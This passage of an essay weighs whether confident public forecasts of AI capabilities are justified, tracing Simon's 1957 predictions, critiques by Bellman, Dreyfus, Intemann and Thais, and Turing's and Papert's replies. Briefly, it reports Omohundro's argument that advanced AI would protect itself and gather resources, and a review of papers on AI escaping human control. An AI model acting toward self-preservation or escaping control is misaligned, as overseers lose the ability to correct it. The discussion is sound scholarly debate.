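# Whether Confident Public Predictions about Future AI Capabilities Are Ethically Justified

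## The 1957 predictions and the charge of irresponsibility

For almost as long as the field has existed, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have publicly predicted what machines will soon be able to do, often with a date. Other people have answered with lists of things that machines will never do. People still disagree about whether anyone should make such confident predictions while researchers dispute what intelligence is. Some critics call the predictions irresponsible. Others accept them if the speaker labels them as guesses worth testing. Still others think an expert who foresees something important, above all a danger, has a duty to announce it. The dispute reached print in 1958, over an after-dinner speech given the previous autumn.

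### The speech in Pittsburgh

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who would later win the Nobel prize in economics, addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to the decisions of organisations, such as how to schedule a factory. Simon had written the address with Allen Newell, a researcher at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US military. The society's journal published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

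Their subject was a gap in their audience's methods, and the blog Conversable Economist reprints the core of the argument. Mathematicians could already deal with well-structured problems, the ones a person can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is different. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, has only a vague goal and can follow no formula. Simon's news was that computers had begun to solve these ill-structured problems too, by means of heuristics: rules of thumb that steer a search towards an answer without guaranteeing one. On the strength of this he made four predictions for the next ten years, which put the deadline at November 1967:

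1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

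He also claimed that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that their abilities would grow quickly until, "in a visible future", they could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Simon told his listeners that he could not lay out the detailed evidence over dinner. He admitted that his assertions were very strong and warned that "examples of successful computer programs for heuristic problem solving are still very few". One program he named had learned to tell two printed characters apart by their shapes. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. One played a fair game of checkers, several knew the rudiments of chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that a competent judge had told Simon was aesthetically interesting.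 He gave the fullest description of a program he had worked on with Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw. It searched for proofs of mathematical theorems, and the three were also using it to predict how people behave when they attempt the same task.

Each of the four predictions thus had a precedent in existing work, though usually just one, and went far beyond it. The Logic Theorist, the proof-finding program, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, according to *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's early attack on the field. That was a striking result for 1957. But *Principia* was a classic of mathematical logic whose theorems mathematicians already knew to be true, and Simon had predicted a theorem that was both important and new.

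Simon expressed caution about his evidence but not about his predictions. He gave no odds or range of dates, and the only exception he allowed in the four predictions was that the chess authorities might refuse the machine entry. A listener who remembered the predictions but forgot the warning would have come away with a much firmer claim than the whole speech supported. Dreyfus later presented the speech to readers this way, opening his critique with the four predictions and the line about thinking machines but omitting the warning.

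### Bellman's letter and the reply

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, had introduced dynamic programming, a method for making decisions that unfold in stages. He was therefore a colleague of Newell's and familiar with computing. The journal received his letter on 20 March 1958, according to *General AI and the principle of optimism*, an Acquisition Talk blog post that reprints the letter's opening.

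In *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) listed the four predictions and then responded with sarcasm. He wrote that people who want to be prophets with honour in their own time and country should follow the "Principle of Optimism", which is never to make negative predictions. The joke reverses the gospel saying that a prophet has no honour at home.

The charge of irresponsibility raises a serious point about incentives, which does not depend on the merits of Simon's programs. A speaker who announces a thinking machine gets attention at once and is not held to account until ten years later. A speaker who says that machines will not do something gets less attention, and one laboratory success can embarrass him at any time. If audiences do treat forecasters this way, the public will hear more optimism than the experts as a group believe. However, some sceptics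 have won fame and respect, which counts against treating this pattern as a general law. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five well-known cases, two of which were attacks on the field's ambitions: Dreyfus's critique and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that running a program does not amount to understanding anything.

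Bellman also objected to the language used about machines. To speak of machines that think, learn and create "without a careful statement as to what is meant by these terms", he wrote, "is irresponsible". *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, quotes this sentence and adds that Bellman saw a kind of mysticism in the use of mental terms for machines.

Simon and Newell (1958) answered in the same issue. Their *Reply* divided the complaint into three charges and addressed each in turn: that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They conceded nothing about the mental words. They wrote that they had offered no special explanation because they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

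This is a bold answer, because Simon and Newell could have said that "learn" was only a technical term among programmers, like "memory" in a computer, and they chose not to. But it doesn't settle Bellman's question, because people disagree about what the words mean even when applied to people. A program that finds a proof by guided trial and error is doing some thinking if thinking is something an observer can see in the way a person works through a problem. The proof shows much less if thinking is the understanding or experience behind the behaviour. The reply therefore rests on a premise, meaning a disputed assumption about mind, intelligence or measurement that a claim about AI depends on. Simon never gave this premise up. Decades later he told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he did not regard the mind as a computer in any metaphorical sense. To him, programs that simulate thought were psychological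 theories with the same standing as the equations of physics.

The disagreement continued twenty-five years after the exchange. In 1983, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books treated the 1957 statement as a boast. The reviewer wrote that little remained for anyone to do by the standards Simon and Newell evidently held, but that if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the prospects for machines with these abilities were very dim. Simon and Newell, however, had said they were using the usual meanings. Both sides claimed to use the words in their ordinary sense, and no experiment with a chess program could settle which side was right.

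### Truth, grounds, wording and harm

The three charges run together several questions that can have different answers.

In March 1958 nobody could show that a forecast for November 1967 was "incorrect", because a dated prediction can't be judged true or false until its date arrives. (The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.) But Bellman could fairly dispute what the speakers knew at the time and whether it supported a claim about the next ten years.

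The chess prediction had some evidence behind it, but not much. Dreyfus found a survey of the game's difficulties that Newell had published in 1955. Newell proposed mechanisms for handling them but judged these "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work". In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that could beat a beginner on a reduced board, and in 1957 another program, on a full board, played two games that Newell, Shaw and Simon called passable for an amateur. It was reasonable to grow more hopeful after these results, but much less reasonable to name a year by which a program would be world champion. In 1958, when their own chess program was not yet fully debugged, the three men still wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to reach the problem-solving power they needed.

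Dreyfus also reports that this program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. This often-repeated loss has no bearing on whether the 1957 predictions were well grounded, because a forecaster can be fairly judged only on what they could have known at the time.

Whether a prediction is responsible depends on the grounds for it, not on whether it comes true. A surgeon who says that an operation works nine times in ten has not deceived a patient for whom it fails, while someone who picks a year at random is reckless even if the guess is right. Doubters can also be right for bad reasons, as was anyone who said in 1958 that no computer would be chess champion by 1967 because machines can only follow orders. When Simon's prediction about chess finally came true, he too was right partly for the wrong reason. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he expected a machine to win by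 using strategies taken from human experts. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by speed of calculation, and one of its programmers said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way".

A speaker can also hold a true belief on good evidence but word it in a way that leaves the audience believing something false. "A machine that learns" may be a fair description of a checkers program to people who have seen the code, but a banquet guest may imagine a machine that learns as a child does. In the sentence that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Bellman called it irresponsible to use undefined words in a statement about the present. Simon and Newell's summary applied "irresponsible" to their predictions instead. The two faults have different remedies. A definition of "think" would have met Bellman's complaint about that word, but the ten-year deadline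 needed better evidence or a wider range of dates.

Calling a prediction "sensationalist" criticizes both its wording and its consequences. Whether a public statement does harm depends on who hears it and what they do next, and Dreyfus traces one case. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their unfinished chess program as good in the opening. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, encouraged by this according to Dreyfus, told a meeting of philosophers in New York that machines could answer a master's moves correctly up to some point in the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven declared that machines were already capable of a good game. Dreyfus was arguing for one side, and he may have overstated how much Wiener relied on that one claim. Still, intelligent people in neighbouring subjects did come to believe and repeat something untrue about what machines could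 do.

False belief among philosophers is a fairly minor harm. Acquisition Talk, with military planning in mind, argues that optimism can move people to take on hard problems, and that it becomes dangerous when an institution locks its plans to the forecast. That danger was not remote in Simon's case, because his audience in Pittsburgh advised organisations on their decisions for a living.

These distinctions also help make sense of Simon's later defence of his predictions, which otherwise sounds stubborn. In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, wrote to ask him where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He said he would make them again in the equivalent position, for the same reasons, and joked, "Some people never seem to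 learn". The claim fails if success means coming true on time, since the chess prediction alone missed by three decades. It makes sense only if a prediction can succeed in some other way, and Simon did not tell Rapaport what that was. His friend Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for her history of the field, recalls in the *Herbert Simon* chapter of *This Could Be Important* that he explained the missed predictions "not entirely convincingly".

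### What kinds of claim are at issue

In this debate, a prediction is a public claim that AI will or will not be able to do something, usually by some date. Predictions differ in what could show them to be true or false, so the justification a speaker needs before making one also differs.

Simon's first three predictions are claims about capabilities, with a date by which they can be checked. A capability is what a system can do, judged by its performance and not by how it works inside, so Deep Blue counts towards the chess prediction even though it won by a method Simon had not expected. The chess prediction is easy to check because the game has rules and a champion. The other two are harder, because people can disagree about which theorems are "important" and how many critics must approve of music before it is "accepted by critics". The fourth prediction differs from the rest because it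 concerns what psychologists will write, not what any machine will do.

A claim that something is possible in principle gives no date for it. The founding example is in the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. The organisers proposed to work from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. Even a hundred years of failure would not refute this, because someone might still find a better description, so the conjecture is a poor guide to what anyone should expect next year.

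Claims of impossibility have the opposite weakness, since a single counterexample refutes them. Armstrong and his colleagues begin *AI prediction case study 1*, a companion to their paper, with a Boeing engineer's belief that no plane would ever be bigger than the model 247, which held ten people. In AI such claims often come with a condition. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that significant progress in two of them would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, so his claim was about digital computers and did not rule out progress with other machines. He was just as critical of people who denied that machines could love or make moral choices without saying what sort of machine they meant. A claim that AI will never do something needs justification as much as a prediction that it will do so within ten years.

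Other forecasters predict that AI will cause great harm, up to the extinction of humanity. One of the five cases that Armstrong and colleagues examine is of this kind. In a paper on "AI drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems, whatever their goals, would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers prevented it. Such a forecast combines a claim about capabilities with claims about how the system will behave and what people will fail to do, so it can be wrong in more ways than a forecast about capabilities alone. But a listener may also have reason to act on it at much lower odds, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn.

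Two terms recur in predictions of every kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the rough one given here doesn't specify whether the machine must match an average adult or the best specialist in each subject, or whether it must work alone for a month or only answer questions. Two speakers can therefore give the same year for AGI while expecting quite different events, or give years far apart while expecting the same machines.

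Simon's "visible future" prediction described something close to AGI long before the term existed, and it had the same flaw, because it specified the range of problems machines would handle but not how well they would handle them. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* points out that he also gave no explicit timeline, although the ten-year predictions in the same speech suggest that he was thinking in decades at most. McCorduck records that in 1965 he did give a timeline, asserting flatly that within twenty years machines would do any job a human could do.

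### How young the field is

AI is usually dated from the Dartmouth workshop, which took place less than a year and a half before the speech. According to Communications of the ACM, the workshop's organisers hoped to find out within eight weeks how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Simon and Newell took part, and they had a head start. About six months before the workshop, Simon had told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine "over Christmas". Even counting from then, the ten-year predictions were based on about two years of experience.

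The field was also conceptually young. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the Dartmouth proposal neither describes human intelligence nor argues about whether machines could have it. The organisers stated a conjecture, called it one, and moved on to their list of problems. That is a respectable way to start a science, but it meant that a speaker announcing the arrival of intelligent machines in 1957 had no agreed account of intelligence to rely on.

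AI as a field is about seventy years old, counting from Dartmouth, but its leading systems are much newer. Several generations of forecasts can now be checked, so forecasters today, unlike Simon, cannot claim that they have no record of past predictions to consult. Programs in Simon's style followed explicit rules, often modelled on human problem solving. Today's leading systems use deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, and which Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe as working without direct inspiration from theories of the mind. Deep learning has old roots but became the dominant method only after 2012. Large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text and used in chatbots and many other applications, are newer still. The first of the current line date from about 2018, and most of the public first encountered them in late 2022.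 A ten-year prediction about them today therefore covers a longer period than the technology has existed, as Simon's prediction did.

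## The case against confident prediction on unsettled premises

Forecasters in a young field have few past results to go on, so they rely on a general assumption about how the field will develop. Critics who call confident predictions irresponsible usually object that the forecasters never tested this assumption and never told the public how much depended on it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first to make this case against AI in detail. Recent critics have repeated it as a complaint about hype, meaning exaggeration of a science's results or prospects that misleads its audience.

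### Early success, then difficulty

Dreyfus was teaching at MIT in the early 1960s. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) reports that students told him computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. RAND hired him to assess its AI research, and in 1965 it released his report over the objections of Newell and Simon.

Dreyfus found a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Machine translation was his clearest example. By 1954 a researcher had built a mechanical dictionary that replaced words one at a time. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on translation himself, recalled that quick progress in the first year convinced many colleagues that a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but these turned out to be the easy ones. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the work over ten years and gained mainly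 a better idea of how complicated language is.

Dated forecasts fared no better. In August 1957 one researcher expected a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance within about two years. In 1959 Bar-Hillel gave five years as the best estimate he knew. In 1963 another translation researcher, Anthony Oettinger, foresaw only machines that could read very uniform type. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 machines were not doing so.

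When progress slows like this, the remaining problems may be harder examples of the same kind, which will be solved with patience, or they may be of a different kind. Two editors of an early AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that on this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon. To show that AI was in the same position as the climber, he needed to say what its programs were missing.

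### What the programs lacked

Dreyfus named three human forms of information processing and called the first fringe consciousness. A chess player thinking aloud in one of Simon's studies begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, far too few to have found the undefended piece by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that the player takes in the whole board at the edge of attention, without examining it item by item.

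People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its way through logic problems. It relied on the programmers having already divided the twelve permitted operations into eight that made large changes and four that made small ones, so Dreyfus attributed the insight to them rather than to the program.

The last ability, ambiguity tolerance, is the capacity to make a meaning exactly as precise as the situation requires. Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which a child looks for his toy box and finds it. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a machine with all such facts because they are endless. Dreyfus added that even a complete list would not help, because no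 machine could search it in time.

With these abilities in hand, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how far he thought digital computers could go.

| Area | Examples | His verdict on digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context make no difference | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Can do it |
| Simple formal: explicit rules and a manageable number of possibilities | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Can do it |
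| Complex formal: explicit rules but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Can do it only to a small extent |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context that nobody has put into rules | Everyday language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Cannot do it |

The scheme explained why the same laboratories kept succeeding and then stalling: they succeeded in the simple areas and then assumed that the others were similar. It fitted the record of 1965 well, but Dreyfus already knew that record when he drew up the scheme, and fitting known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

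### The untested assumption

Researchers might still have had good reason to expect the difficulties to pass. Dreyfus thought their only reason was what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate steps like those of a digital computer. If that assumption is true, every failure means only that nobody has found the right steps yet, and optimism is sensible.

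Newell and Simon offered evidence that thought proceeds in discrete steps. They compared the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program that works by reducing the difference between its current position and its goal, with the spoken reasoning of a person given the same problem. The program accounted for what the person did with five exceptions, some of them serious. They still concluded that they had a general framework for understanding how people solve problems. Dreyfus objected that this was circular. The programs were supposed to be the evidence that thought proceeds in discrete steps, but he argued that only someone who already believed this could treat the exceptions as details to fix later.

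Some also argued from principle that because a digital computer can process any information stated completely and unambiguously, it should be able to do whatever the mind does. Dreyfus answered that this follows only if people's knowledge can be stated that way, which was the point in dispute. He granted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought solving even the simplest of them would take prohibitively long.

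In 1972 Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, replaced the single assumption with four:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete operations, as a computer does with its switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by manipulating symbols according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that people can express all knowledge in such rules, so that a machine could reproduce intelligent behaviour even if human beings don't think by rules themselves.
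- The ontological assumption concerns the world people think about. In the wording of *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science*, the data we use in thought consist of "discrete, determinate, and explicit pieces".

Separating the assumptions made it harder for a defender to slip from one to another. Someone who gave up the psychological assumption could still fall back on the epistemological one, and Brey regards the attack on the epistemological assumption as Dreyfus's most important criticism. Brey illustrates it with the word "hot", which can mean high in temperature or strongly spiced. A program needs a rule to choose between these meanings. The rule might be to choose "spiced" when the text is about food, but people also complain that a Mexican dish is too hot to touch. So the program needs another rule for when to apply the first, then another for when to apply that one, and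 so on without end.

Dreyfus was more restrained about the biological and psychological assumptions. According to Brey, he held that psychology and brain research had produced no good evidence for them, but that nobody had conclusively disproved them.

### From assumption to misleading the public

Taken together, the report and the book support an argument with six steps:

1. AI programs did well at tasks whose rules and relevant facts a programmer could state in full.
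2. Researchers expected similar success at everything else, because they assumed that all intelligent activity is of one kind and differs only in complexity.
3. They treated this assumption as an axiom, although it was a hypothesis that their own results had not confirmed.
4. Without it, success at the simple tasks gives little reason to expect success at the others, and repeated failure there begins to count as evidence against it.
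5. Researchers nevertheless announced what machines would soon do, often with dates, and did not say that the forecasts depended on the assumption.
6. Outsiders could not see the gap, so they took a disputed hypothesis for an established result, and the researchers had misled them.

The first four steps criticise the science, and a reader can accept them without blaming anyone. A reviewer of the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books had questions about its argument but still accepted that small early successes had led to overconfidence. The last two steps make the moral charge, which needs evidence about how people spoke and what others came to believe.

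Dreyfus gave examples of AI results that were made to sound more impressive than they were. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. The proof was of an elementary theorem about triangles and was already known around the year 300. In 1962 Simon published an article on a program that found brilliant finishes to chess games. The program considered only attacks in which every move gives check, which greatly reduces the number of possibilities. Simon mentioned this restriction, but according to Dreyfus he did not stress it and left readers thinking that the method would extend to the rest of the game.

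Neither case involves a lie. Ashby was apparently fooled himself, and Dreyfus describes the researchers as "hypnotized" by their assumption. His evidence best fits a charge of negligence, because these people, unlike their listeners, were in a position to notice what their forecasts depended on. AI researchers also disputed the substance of Dreyfus's critique. In the reply excerpted in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT denied that the philosophers Dreyfus relied on had any bearing on whether robots are feasible.

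### Hype as a failure of communication

Dreyfus never explained how far scientists speaking in public may go beyond the evidence. Some overreach is unavoidable, because every prediction goes beyond what anyone has observed. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, Intemann (2022) tries to say when overreach becomes a fault.

She lists five goals of scientific communication: being accurate, being understood, giving people the information they need to make predictions, arousing interest, and building trust. These goals can conflict. She defines hype as exaggeration of a science's benefits, or of the evidence for them, that sacrifices the goals most important to a particular audience for the sake of enthusiasm. Hype doesn't require a false statement or an intention to deceive. For example, a newspaper article about an early trial of stem cells in eighteen stroke patients can report each fact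 correctly and still leave readers believing that the treatment works, even though the trial was designed only to test its safety.

Calling something hype therefore involves two value judgements, one about which goals matter most to the audience and one about how much evidence is enough. For the second, she draws on the idea of inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting or asserting a claim that proves false, or withholding one that proves true. The worse the results of a mistake, the more evidence a speaker needs. Several national leaders promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on two studies with fewer than forty patients each. People with lupus then faced shortages of a drug they depended on, and some COVID patients refused to join trials of other treatments.

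The same reasoning can also reduce the evidence needed before speaking publicly. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that a chemical leaching from plastic cages damaged the eggs of her mice. She warned the public about baby bottles, though she had little evidence about the effects on humans. Intemann calls inappropriate exaggeration of risks "alarmism", but thinks Hunt was not alarmist if even limited evidence of grave harm to children is enough to justify a warning.

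Simon's speech is mixed by this standard. His warning about how few programs had succeeded helped give his listeners an accurate picture, but his bare ten-year deadlines encouraged enthusiasm and gave them no way to judge how far to rely on those predictions.

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) proposes a stricter rule for AI. She counts as hype any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means reproducible research with precisely described results that hold outside the original experiment. A high score on a multiple-choice test, for instance, does not justify saying that a model understands language. Theoretical support means a statistical or mathematical proof. Thais places the burden of proof on researchers and developers, who also have a funding incentive to exaggerate.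 She describes the expectation of AGI in the near future as perhaps the most widespread belief about AI without a scientific basis.

The two definitions can classify the same claim differently. Suppose a team applying for a grant tells a panel of specialists that its new training method could produce reliable household robots within five years. Nobody has demonstrated or proved this, so it is hype by Thais's definition. Intemann would probably accept it, because the panel can judge the promise for itself and a grant application is a proper place to argue for an idea's potential. She too may object if the team repeats the claim to a newspaper, since most readers cannot check it.

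Thais's rule is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on the audience, but it is too broad. No one can demonstrate a capability that doesn't exist yet, so on a literal reading every forecast of a new capability is hype, including a cautious one with odds attached. Intemann's account allows forecasts and even requires some, since she counts helping people to predict among the goals of communication. But under her account, two reasonable people can disagree about whether a given forecast is hype and have no measurement to settle it.

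### What papers on existential risk take for granted

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) extends the criticism of hype, most of which concerns promises, to forecasts of catastrophe. It examines the assumptions in peer-reviewed papers about AI escaping human control. The three researchers searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 items. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, which left 81, and at least two researchers read each one. They looked at how the papers define AI and risk, how they handle time and probability, and what material and social conditions they consider.

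They found that many papers' definitions measure AI against humans, often by its results in games and tests. A considerable proportion also tied loss of control to machine consciousness, sentience or autonomy. They say these papers tend to assume that AI could attain such states, without offering evidence, and rarely define AGI well.

Numerical predictions were still common. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%. A third speculated that systems built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make speculation seem objective. Their criticism is fair, particularly of the last figure, because an estimate to a hundredth of a percent implies knowledge that nobody has. But a vague phrase such as "a real possibility"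 hides the same ignorance and makes it harder to show later that the speaker was wrong.

The starkest result is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, energy, money, infrastructure or politics on which AI development depends. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. The reviewers therefore advise that speculation about the future is useful when it rests on strong premises about the present.

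The review mostly reports its findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", without counts, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 81 papers rest on a premise about consciousness. That number matters because a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. Omohundro's argument about AI drives, for instance, does not depend on a premise about inner experience. The review also acknowledges that its databases leave out the books and blogs where much of this debate takes place.

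Bareis and colleagues also conclude more than their findings support. They hold that these scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, and they show that many papers leave important premises undefended. They conclude that the scenarios are "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems it would be nice to have, rather than plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. But a badly defended premise may still be true, so their review gives good reason to distrust the confidence of many of these papers but much weaker reason to think the danger is small.

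### The shared norm, and whether Dreyfus met it

These critics disagree about definitions, but all of them hold speakers to roughly the same norm: public confidence must not exceed what the premises support. Some simple arithmetic shows what this asks of a forecaster. Call the forecast F and the disputed assumption A. Then

P(F) = P(F if A is true) × P(A) + P(F if A is false) × P(not A).

In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would do any human job within twenty years. To use invented numbers, suppose he had thought there was a 50% chance that all thinking consists of discrete steps, and had given his prediction an 80% chance if that was true and 10% if it was false. The prediction would then have a 45% chance overall, and nobody should announce a 45% chance as something that will happen. Under the norm, he could still mention the prediction, but he should give the 45% figure, or at least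 name the assumption so that listeners can put in their own odds. Some forecasts of performance may depend very little on any theory of mind, and for those the two conditional figures would be close.

The formula applies equally to people who predict failure, which leads to the best objection to the critics' case, that the norm would have silenced Dreyfus. Doubt about A is not enough to show that F is false. A sceptic who says that machines will never do something must also show that they could not do it in some other way.

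Dreyfus did not show this, and for much of his report he did not claim to. He wrote that no one had offered an argument against the possibility of continuing progress, that only experiment could determine how far better machines and programs would go, and that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that current difficulties suggest "the boundary is near", and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". He also declared everyday language and the rest of the non-formal area wholly out of reach of digital computers. That verdict rested on a disputed description of human experience and a guess that nobody could get round it by brute simulation. Those grounds were too weak for the verdict in 1965, even setting aside the fact that language models running on digital computers now easily handle the box in the pen.

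Dreyfus's later work has the same weakness. In 1972 he argued that his opponents had to explain intelligence without appealing to the body, which he thought intelligence required. Brey finds it unclear whether Dreyfus meant that intelligence is spread through the body or only that it needs a body to develop. Brey considers the first claim implausible for abstract reasoning, since people who are paralysed or have lost limbs still think perfectly well.

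A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the promise. That justifies his saying there was "no good reason to expect a computer chess champion by 1967", since the claim requires no theory of the mind and he had ample evidence for it. But his claim that success in whole areas of intelligence must wait for an entirely different sort of computer is itself a prediction, so the reply doesn't cover it. Under the norm, he could have published nearly all of his report, with "may be near" unchanged in both places.

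But a more guarded report might have had fewer readers. According to Brey, Dreyfus's report almost immediately became central to a heated worldwide debate, and many influential AI researchers later took his criticisms seriously and built on his ideas. If that influence excuses his overconfidence, Simon's can be excused on the same grounds, since bold promises and early successes also brought money and talented young researchers into AI.

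## The case for openly labelled conjecture

Under the norm that public confidence must not exceed what the premises support, a speaker may still announce a very bold guess, provided the audience knows it is a guess. Some defenders of bold prediction think a young field should use this freedom. Researchers have to choose what to work on long before they can show it will succeed, and outsiders can criticise researchers' hopes only if they hear about them. On this view, the harm comes from mistaking a guess for knowledge, which a clear label prevents.

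### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

The British mathematician Alan Turing defended openly labelled conjecture in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), seven years before Simon's speech. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine without seeing either and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

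He shared these beliefs because, he wrote, "no useful purpose is served by concealing" them. He rejected the popular view that scientists move from one established fact to the next and are never influenced by unproved conjecture. Conjectures matter, he wrote, because they suggest useful lines of research, and "no harm can result" as long as it is clear which statements are proved facts and which are conjectures.

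Turing kept to his own rule unusually well. Later in the paper he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. He offered two analogies, one of which compared a mind where each idea sets off others to an atomic pile, and called them "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than arguments. He thought the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

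Turing showed his working where he could make an estimate. Published guesses at the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and thought that only a small part of it served the higher kinds of thinking, so 10⁹ ought to be enough. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might write the whole program (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion) if they discarded nothing. A reader who thinks the brain needs more storage can see which number to change.

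The estimate also suggested a line of research, as Turing said conjectures do. Sixty programmers working for fifty years would be slow, so he looked for a faster method and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He had already tried this on a small scale, though he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Deep learning later took a similar approach.

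Turing was equally strict about negative predictions. He noted that people who said a machine would never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream usually offered no support. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. In the same way, he wrote, most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The claim that a machine will never do something is also a conjecture, so by his rule it should be labelled as one.

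The paper was less neutral than it may sound here. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, said that Turing meant it less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda" (quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint). An advocate can be honest about the gaps in his case but has little reason to dwell on them, and Turing's admission that he lacked convincing arguments comes twelve pages after the forecast.

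### Papert's countercharge

Seymour Papert thought that Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known critic, had been far more careless than the researchers he attacked. In January 1968 Papert wrote a long memo, which The Daily Papert reproduces, arguing that Dreyfus's discussion was "irresponsible". Papert said he did not care whether Dreyfus believed that machines would play chess, but he objected to Dreyfus's reasons. He thought Dreyfus had most of his facts wrong, understood little about programming, and treated his own failure to imagine a method as evidence that none existed.

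Newell and Simon had reported the difficulties of particular programs as technical problems. According to Papert, Dreyfus collected these reports and declared that no program could ever overcome the difficulties. Dreyfus argued, for example, that any digital computer would take too long to search an enormous list. This would be true of someone who looked up a telephone number by reading the directory from the first page, but alphabetical order makes that unnecessary, and computer scientists had even better methods. Dreyfus also emphasized that one robot needed minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to write and change. The time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press.

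If Papert is right about this, critics have obligations too. Labelled conjecture works only when researchers report their failures, and if critics treat those reports as proof of impossibility, researchers have a reason to be less frank next time.

Papert also offered a more careful way to say that machines cannot do something. He distinguished four kinds of barrier:

- A Turing barrier is absolute, because no finite machine could ever do the task.
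- A theory barrier exists when nobody yet knows how to do it.
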